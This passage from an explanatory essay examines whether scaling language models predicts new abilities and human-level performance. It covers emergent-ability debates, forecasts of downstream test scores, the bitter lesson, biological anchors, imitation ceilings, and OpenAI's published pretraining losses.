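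Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives full credit for a multiple-choice question if the model's top choice is right and none otherwise. The 92% is strong evidence only if those two rules account for a much smaller share of BIG-Bench's scores overall. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's published outputs. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

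This explains the arithmetic results convincingly, but it doesn't cover everything. Wei and colleagues had already considered it, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers fell even while scores stayed flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because they couldn't predict from the loss when scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the steps are not independent. If a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same attempts, it will complete the task more often than p^10 implies, so the formula gives the shape of the curve better than its values. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought their work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

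Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, saying that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Its wording is better, because an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run at all. In the table, a model that completes the task 61% of the time is useful in a way that one with a 1.8% success rate isn't, even though the loss didn't drop suddenly. To predict that change, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the task has and how fast the loss on each is falling.

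### Thresholds in the loss itself

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compared models' test scores with their pretraining loss rather than their size. They trained more than 30 models of the same design, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. For the three main models, they also tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens during training. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores regardless of their size or how long they had trained, so a small model with a lot of training could match a larger one with less.

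On eight of the twelve tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems given in both English and Chinese. Their shared threshold is surprising, given how different they are. Du and colleagues suggest that they are simply harder than the other eight.

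To check whether the scoring rule had created the threshold, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the model gave to the correct answer stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2, just as accuracy had. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was already improving before that threshold. But a model that gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. The early models scored above 0.75 because they gave high probabilities to wrong answers. Their scores fell to 0.75 as they spread probability more evenly across the options, with no sign that they could identify the right answer.

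The threshold on these two exams therefore still appears with continuous metrics, which is the best evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the mathematics problems. Those problems take several steps and earn credit only for the final answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could still apply to them. Scores also climb gradually, rather than jump, once loss has passed the threshold.

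Developers can use this finding to compare models better, but not to foresee the next threshold, because Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 by training models past it. That value also applies only to their text and vocabulary.

### Predicting test scores before training

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to predict an ability. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company recorded predictions of GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, before it finished training the model. It made these predictions by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' success rates. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

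For its coding forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and published a graph for the third-easiest group. It called the predictions "very accurate" for problems on which it could measure the success rates of several smaller models. The method extends a trend in the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm, so it can't make a forecast for a problem that no smaller model ever solves. The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted the wrong direction.

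Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict scores on many tests at once. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Their method has two stages. The first predicts loss from compute, and the second predicts the average error rate on the tests from loss:

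Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error rate of random guessing, and the constants k and γ describe how the error rate drops as loss falls. Using about a twentieth of the compute that the largest model needed, they predicted its average error over 17 tests. For the model trained on a collection called RedPajama, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate. The same method missed by 0.4% and 2.9% on the other two collections, so the first figure was partly luck. When they left a single model of 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the RedPajama prediction was off by 10.6%.

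Predictions for individual tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, they missed by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training text. The errors for MMLU were under 3%, but the formula was probably just predicting a score near chance. The largest model used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than any model that Wei and colleagues saw beat chance on MMLU. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tests because at least one model with only 154 million parameters already scored 10 percentage points above chance on each.

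In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tests in the same data individually. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Both papers' results can hold, despite their seemingly contradictory titles, because errors on individual tests partly cancel in an average.

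Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend for a single test can depend on details of the experiment. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed better on the CoQA test at a given loss than models trained on another collection, C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A common-sense test that gave an irregular curve in Gadre and colleagues' experiments gave a clean one in another team's. Conversely, a reading test seemed to have no trend in the other team's data because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may remove it. They are right that a developer has to check each test before relying on a forecast.

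A team at Apple gave a more optimistic answer. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss stage and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula to each of 12 tests:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. The last column of the table above follows this formula, with A = 8 and α = 0.30. Researchers can therefore forecast with the same S-shaped curve that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain apparent jumps, provided they can already measure its lower part. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why the formula works.

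Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct formula for accuracy to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the true accuracy, and ranged from 0.6% on a science quiz to 13.4% on a newer coding test. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 2%. Two versions of the two-stage method, which predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy, had average errors above 6%, although their curves often fitted the existing data better. The researchers attribute this to errors in predicted loss that grow during the conversion.

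The table compares the three attempts. The GPT-4 figure for distance is the one Krajewski and colleagues give.

| | GPT-4 forecast | Gadre and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Success rate on groups of coding problems | Average error over 17 tests | Accuracy on each of 12 tests |
| Compute of target, relative to models in the fit | About 1,000 times | 20 times | Up to 6.7 times |
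| Relative error | "Very accurate", with no figure | 0.05% to 2.9% for the largest model | 4.7% on average |
| Starting ability | Smaller models solve some of the problems | A small model beats chance by 10 points | Models in the fit beat chance by 5 points |

The last row matters most. All three methods extend a trend that has already begun, so they can predict how much better models will get at something smaller models can partly do, but not the first appearance of an ability. The training text also has to stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, accuracy on general questions still followed the formula, but accuracy on code and mathematics was no better than chance. Both academic-style studies also tested models straight after pretraining, and later training can change the scores a great deal.

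*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.03. A larger model might give the right answer 0.10, as a forecaster expected. It would get the question right if it gave the wrong answer 0.09, but not if it gave it 0.12. The forecaster has to predict both probabilities, and a small error in either can make the predicted score wrong.

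Poor tuning also adds noise. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not reliably find a scaling law even for loss. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one. They expect forecasts of test scores to have the same problem, and they note that better metrics have reduced but not eliminated the irregularity in those scores.

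### Knowing that models will improve without knowing how

The 2026 paper also relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that extends Du and colleagues' result. Models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their network designs or vocabularies differ. This is good evidence that lower loss brings ability. But researchers can use the finding to predict a new model's abilities only if an earlier model has reached the same loss, and developers at the frontier have no such model.

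Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this in a 2026 OpenAI post arguing for loss as a shared measure of progress. He attributes a succession of abilities to the falling loss of the company's models, from GPT-2's coherent paragraphs to recent models' skill in mathematics and cybersecurity. But he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. He expects more new abilities as loss falls further, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

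His account of mathematics shows why new abilities are hard to foresee. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and "groundbreaking results" began when it switched to a model with a lower loss. An unsolved problem is an extreme all-or-nothing test, so if the earlier models had solved none, the method OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's coding scores would have had nothing to extrapolate from. Partial progress on the proofs might have given some warning, but only if someone had found a way to score it.

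Pachocki matched these abilities to levels of loss after the fact, and he concedes that loss doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. His account is therefore better evidence for a general link between loss and ability than for any particular threshold.

A forecast that the next model will be better is thus much safer than a forecast of what it will be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin demand that believers in scaling name the ability, the test and the compute in advance. OpenAI roughly did this for GPT-4's coding, but nobody has shown how to do it for an ability that no existing model has. Pachocki responds to this problem by proposing that developers agree on limits to loss itself, and not go past each one until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would apply even if nobody could name the abilities that lie beyond it. There may be fewer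 such abilities than he expects, since Du and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees new thresholds at larger scales.

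## Why might scaling carry machines past human ability?

Nobody can extrapolate a trend for an ability that no model has shown yet, so people who expect scaling to reach and surpass human ability need other arguments. They draw on the history of AI, a theory of what prediction requires, comparisons with the brain, and a calculation that converts loss into a length of text.

### The bitter lesson

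The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It has three premises:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than they planned for.
2. Building human knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off.
3. Search (working through many possibilities) and learning go on improving as compute grows.

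Sutton concludes from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods built on search and learning win in the long run. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

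A conclusion about human-level ability also depends on the same methods working for the rest of human thinking. Sutton expects them to because he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should build in only the means of discovering them. His argument is a better explanation of why hand-coding fails than of why search and learning will succeed.

Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, also relied on human chess knowledge as well as speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay that it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of them taken from chess expertise. One feature concerned rooks that share a file with a pawn able to capture, and Deep Blue's designers thought it was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Speed alone would not have been enough. A typical position has about 35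 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means examining 35^10, or nearly 3 × 10^15, positions. That would have taken Deep Blue about 160 days, and looking one move further would have taken 35 times as long. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that naive brute force fails in virtually every serious problem, and that breakthroughs have come from finding ways to search less.

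The later history of chess supports Sutton better. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules and no hand-made features. It became better than any person. Nielsen accepts this as support but complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that on 1997 computers AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

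Nielsen also objects that Sutton chose cases that favor his lesson. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and mathematical insight has brought far more progress in factoring whole numbers than faster chips have. Sutton could answer that these aren't AI problems, but Nielsen thinks that would define AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly. The objection shows that the lesson doesn't hold for computing in general. It is weaker against the claim about human-level ability, because most of the tasks still in dispute are ones people can do without being able to write down how, and Sutton's four cases are all more or less like that.

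Gary Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) instead draws the line between closed-ended tasks, such as games, object classification and speech recognition, and open-ended ones, such as common sense. Language models have weakened this objection, since conversation is about as open-ended as a task gets, and a 2026 reassessment by Econlib counts them as evidence for Sutton. But they may be an odd example of his lesson, and Sutton himself has doubts about whether they are one. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* explains that a game-playing program can generate as many games as its compute allows, but a language model learns from text that people had to write. It therefore depends on human knowledge more than ever, even though programmers no longer build in their own.

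The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a broader version of this complaint in *A Better Lesson*, within days of Sutton's essay. Image networks work well partly because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the training data, write the labels and design the training procedure. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore all this human work. He is right that it should count, but it is more general than writing 8,000 rules about chess, and a team can often reuse it on the next problem.

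So the historical record is a good reason to prefer methods that can make use of more compute, but it doesn't show how much compute human-level ability would take.

### What perfect prediction would require

The pseudonymous blogger Gwern Branwen made the argument for language models in particular, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern defends the strong scaling hypothesis, on the grounds that sophisticated behaviour is the easiest way for a large network to get its loss down on varied data. The reasoning goes like this:

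1. What people write depends on logic, causes, motives and facts about the world.
2. A model that misses any of these makes prediction errors that a model with a grasp of them would avoid.
3. Training reduces prediction errors.
4. With enough data, parameters and compute, training therefore produces a model that grasps them.

Gwern describes what a language model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. (Bits use base-2 logarithms. The earlier examples used natural logarithms, which give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and by about 2 the model's sentences have started to make sense.

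After that, important improvements barely lower the loss. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit to its loss on average, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead would lower the loss by far less. Gwern estimates that human readers score around 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time, and argues that this gap reflected everything the models still misunderstood.

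Gwern argues that a network memorises examples at first, because that is quicker, and learns the underlying rule only when the training set is so large and varied that memorising it would take up more of the network. For example, there are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and a table of their sums soon takes up more space than a procedure for adding. This is the most convincing form of the compression argument, because it also explains why small models trained on little data disappoint.

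The argument's weak point is the phrase "with enough". Gwern had never found the argument convincing as theory, and lists ways it could fail: training might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, or the network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind. Gwern reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second comes from a formula that gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. Loss therefore fell more slowly than Gwern thought, but the new abilities also came with a smaller fall in loss.

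*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, includes a different reply. The sceptic argues that intelligence does the compressing, but the result isn't itself intelligent. Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity. A student who has learned relativity has Einstein's result without his ability. A language model may be like the student, and the training algorithm may have done the part that took intelligence.

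Few-shot prompting is some evidence against this. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, so training had given it some ability to learn as well as knowledge. Gwern explains this by compression too. Web text contains so many small, slightly different tasks that one general method of picking up patterns takes less room than a separate method for each. But picking up a pattern from five examples is much easier than coming up with relativity.

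Genewein and colleagues connect the argument to a mathematical ideal called Solomonoff induction. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as more data arrives. It makes the fewest prediction errors possible on average over all computable worlds, weighted by the same preference for shorter programs. No computer can run it, but pretraining on a large part of the internet can be seen as a rough approximation that improves with scale, and adding planning to such a predictor would in theory produce a general agent. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", which is fair, because a guarantee about the ideal doesn't establish how closely a feasible amount of compute can approximate it.

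Gwern's view has also changed. Goedecke reports in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that Gwern has since written a long essay about why language models lack truly flexible, human-like intelligence and how a different way of training might produce it.

### Comparisons with the brain

Human-level ability is physically possible, since the brain achieves it on about 20 watts of power. If intelligence depends mainly on the amount of computation, machines should begin to match people around when they match the brain's computing capacity. According to Gwern's summary, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that an affordable machine would rival a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and a person in the 2020s. Gwern counted AlexNet and GPT-3 as signs that Moravec's prediction was on schedule.

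Comparisons between species give the idea some support. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Evolution may therefore have produced human intelligence largely by scaling up an existing design. But the same research found that rodent brains gain far fewer neurons than primate brains for the same increase in size. Some designs scale better than others, and the primate evidence doesn't show whether the transformer is one of them.

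Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was the most thorough attempt to turn the comparison into a date. It defined "transformative" AI as having an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra took the brain to perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in a person's first 32 years. This was her low estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model. Her high estimate, about 10^41, covered the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She put most of her probability between the two, on estimates of the compute needed to train a network about as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for each amount, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

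Training compute passed the low estimate in 2022, when Google trained PaLM, but no change on the scale of the industrial revolution followed. Cotra had given that estimate little weight, so this counts against the simplest brain comparison more than against her forecast. The evidence against her assumption about algorithms is stronger. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year, which would halve it in less than eight months. Over five years, their rate gives a gain of about 240 times, compared with about 4 times at hers.

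In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, in part because she thought a less demanding kind of training might be enough. It's too early to judge either date, but the change shows that a date calculated this way can shift by decades when one input changes. Her lowest and highest estimates were 17 orders of magnitude apart, which left plenty of room for such shifts.

### From loss to a length of text

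Cotra turned to biology because there was no accepted way to infer a model's ability from its loss. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, of Epoch AI, proposed one, the direct approach. It uses loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows what probability the model would give to each token, and what probability the true distribution of human writing gives it. When a person wrote the text, each token favours "person" by a little on average. The average shift, in the logarithm of the odds, is the model's loss minus the irreducible loss, which is to say the reducible loss. So the number of tokens the judge needs is roughly:

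n ≈ ln K / (L − E)

K is the strength of evidence the judge wants, L is the model's loss and E is the irreducible loss. If the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, K is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reducible loss, L − E, is 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page of print.

That is still some way off under current scaling formulas. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has a reducible loss of about 0.157, and the judge needs only 29 tokens. A hundred times the compute lowers the reducible loss to 0.069 and raises the number of tokens the judge needs to 67. Lowering the reducible loss to 0.01 would take about five million times Chinchilla's compute, or 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

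The last step of the argument goes from producing text to doing work. If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a researcher's, the model can presumably do whatever part of research goes into writing them. Patel uses a figure of 10^35 FLOP for output that matches a person's over the length of a paper. This is better read as a generous upper limit than as a forecast, because human judges are much worse than the ideal judge, so a model would need less compute to fool them. A model might also do useful research even if its writing were easy to recognize as a machine's.

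In other respects the calculation overstates the model's performance. It depends on the irreducible loss, and the two published estimates of it differ by 0.12, twelve times the reducible loss in the example. Even an error of 0.005, which would make the true reducible loss 0.015, would cut the number of tokens the judge needs from 460 to 307.

Predicting human text is also different from producing it. Developers measure loss on text that people wrote, but the judge would read text the model wrote. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that at each token it gives 1% of its probability to something no person would write. On human text this adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, to the loss, which is exactly the reducible loss in the example. But when the model writes, it will make such a slip about once every 100 tokens, and one slip is enough for the judge to identify it as a machine.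 It has only about a 1% chance of writing 460 tokens without a slip. Post-training may well remove these slips, but we can't tell from the pretraining loss whether it has.

### Do imitators stop at the human level?

The imitation-ceiling objection is that even if the direct approach works perfectly, it only produces a model that nobody can tell from a person. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Given the opening moves of a beginner's chess game, a model gets a lower loss by predicting a beginner's next move than by predicting a brilliant one. Once the model matches the distribution of human text, further pretraining can't improve it.

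Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. A model trained on human text inherits human concepts and recombines them. They doubt that a model trained only on text from before Newton would arrive at general relativity, however much text it had, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. People developed those concepts through centuries of observation and experiment. The thought experiment is persuasive about text alone, but nobody has run it at scale, and a person confined to the same texts would probably have failed too.

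One reply to the objection is that a language model has to predict many writers. The same network must continue a chemistry paper, a legal judgment and a poem in Urdu, so a good predictor ends up with wider knowledge than any one of those writers. It may also outperform them at their own work by averaging out their errors. If most weak chess players find the right move in a position and the rest blunder in different ways, the most common move is the right one, and a model that chooses it avoids the blunders. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found this effect. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it chose its most probable moves. Averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, and 1,500 is still an ordinary club player's rating.

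Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. An author can easily multiply 53 by 59 and write "3,127 = 53 × 59", but a model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to find the factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used examples like this in 2023 to argue that predicting text can require more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. He is right about the task, but training may not bring a model anywhere near mastering it, because such lines are rare and solving them barely lowers the average loss.

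There is direct evidence that machines can predict text better than people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, one in which people guessed the next token and another in which they judged how likely different tokens were. People did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with Gwern's figure of 0.7 bits per character for people. Such estimates go back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 guessing experiments, whose results ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. People also have little practice at turning a hunch into a probability.

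Whatever the exact human figure, the small models in the experiment predicted text better than people did, so human performance is not a ceiling on the training task. But those models could do little of what people can do, so better average prediction doesn't amount to human-level ability, as Patel's sceptic concludes. The likely explanation is the one Gwern gives for the last few hundredths of a bit. A model can predict better on average because it knows spelling, names and set phrases better than people do, yet still do worse on the few tokens that depend on reasoning.

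None of these replies depends on reinforcement learning, but they concern what a model has learned, and however much it has learned, a pretrained model will still continue a beginner's game with beginner's moves. Developers have to use prompting or post-training to get the better answer, which requires someone who can tell which answer is better.

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a machine surpassing people, and it learned without any human games, so human play did not limit it. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would on its own. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger. But this loop needs rules that a computer can simulate exactly and an indisputable result. It also relies entirely on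 reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about what pretraining on more text would do.

The two methods can work together. Patel's believer notes that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model sometimes succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves one problem in 100 will give the algorithm about ten successes to learn from, while a model that solves one in a million will almost certainly give it none. Pretraining on human work can get a model to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further, perhaps beyond anything in the training text.

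This combined route is the best argument for passing the human level, and it is strongest where results are easy to check, as with a program that must pass its tests or a formal proof that a computer can verify. A business strategy or a theory in biology has no such check. Still, people can often recognise better work than they can produce, and Patel's believer thinks models can too, which leaves some room above the human level. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of fast, reliable feedback on general abilities beyond the human level among the main obstacles to further progress. More compute won't speed up that feedback where the only real test is an experiment that has to wait for a living organism to grow.

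## Did pretraining stop improving after GPT-4?

Reinforcement learning works best on a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time, so it matters whether pretrained models are still getting better. In late 2024 many people thought they had stopped improving. Headlines called scaling dead, and companies had reportedly stopped seeing enough return to keep increasing pretraining compute at the old pace, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. OpenAI's next two big releases seemed to confirm this view. In late 2026 the company published a series of its pretraining losses, which makes it possible to check part of the claim.

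### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In December 2024 Sutskever told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that the field had reached "peak data" and that there is only one internet. His complaint differs from the one in the headlines, because a scaling law can still hold when a developer runs out of text. In the Chinchilla example, the published formula gives a data penalty of 0.163, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens could not get its loss below about 1.85, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla.

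In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its other recent models, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Some reactions to the release were muted. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* began as a list of ideas about AI drafted a couple of weeks before the launch. It reports that GPT-5 gave no reason to change any of them, and takes that as a sign of how uneventful the release was.

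GPT-5 can't show that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have failed, because OpenAI didn't attempt one. GPT-4.5 is better evidence of a problem with pretraining, since OpenAI built it and people found it underwhelming.

### Too few chips, and better uses for them

The rival explanation is that OpenAI couldn't spare the chips. By You's estimate, the company had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, and a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Another calculation in Transformer gives a much higher number. According to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Newer chips are about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would take 25,000 × 100 / 3, or more than 800,000 chips, for about as long. Even the lower figure is 40% of OpenAI's chips. The company also needed chips to run experiments and to serve its users, which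 took 44% of its compute by one estimate.

A hundredfold jump every two years also requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. Even a jump every three years requires it to grow nearly fivefold each year. Only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was thought to be big enough to host a training run that large alone, and connecting several sites makes training less efficient.

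Other uses of the same compute also improved models more at the time. Training models to reason at length gave comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, at least for a while. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and would be competitive again once the returns on reasoning fell to a similar level. Companies also used a lot of compute on small experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a long run.

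xAI's Grok 4 suggests why those experiments were worth paying for. xAI pretrained it on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had. That's plausible, but a sceptic could cite the same model as a case of scale failing to pay.

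The chip shortage is a good explanation for GPT-5 but a weaker one for GPT-4.5, which the economic half of the argument explains better. A bigger model can be better at prediction and still be a poor purchase if the same money buys a larger improvement elsewhere. These diminishing returns match what the scaling laws had predicted, so they aren't evidence that pretraining has stopped improving models. You expected the first 10^27 FLOP pretraining run in 2027.

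### OpenAI publishes its losses

Outsiders arguing about this had test scores and guesses about compute, but not the losses. In November 2026 OpenAI published some of them in Pachocki's post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post reports the log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the earlier examples, of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Base models are models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out of training.

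Raising e to the negative of the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens that came next. The table shows this figure next to each loss and includes a result that Microsoft reported on the same test set.

| Base model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
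| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The mathematics model therefore assigns the right token a probability about seven percentage points higher than GPT-4 does. That gain looks tiny next to the difference in what the two models can do. Gwern's argument about the last few hundredths of a bit would explain this, though the figures alone can't confirm it.

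All of these losses are far below 1.82, the corrected estimate of the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula. This doesn't contradict the formula, because the irreducible loss depends on the kind of text and the vocabulary. Code is full of closing brackets, repeated variable names and standard phrases, so it is much easier to predict than web text. Pachocki starts with GPT-3.5 because the data OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

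Microsoft's result is a partial outside check, although Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, as saying the company used OpenAI's test set with permission. MAI-2 Base also divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's models do, so the numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman said the model was roughly on par with the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

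In October he had made a bolder claim to his own staff. He told them that the model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Microsoft's model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 80 billion of them for any one token. The compute claim relies on Microsoft's private knowledge of OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the two companies can check it.

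### Almost three flat years

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, treats the series as confirmation of what he had been arguing for a year (Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). He thinks pretraining kept improving but was boring, and people paid attention to reasoning models instead.

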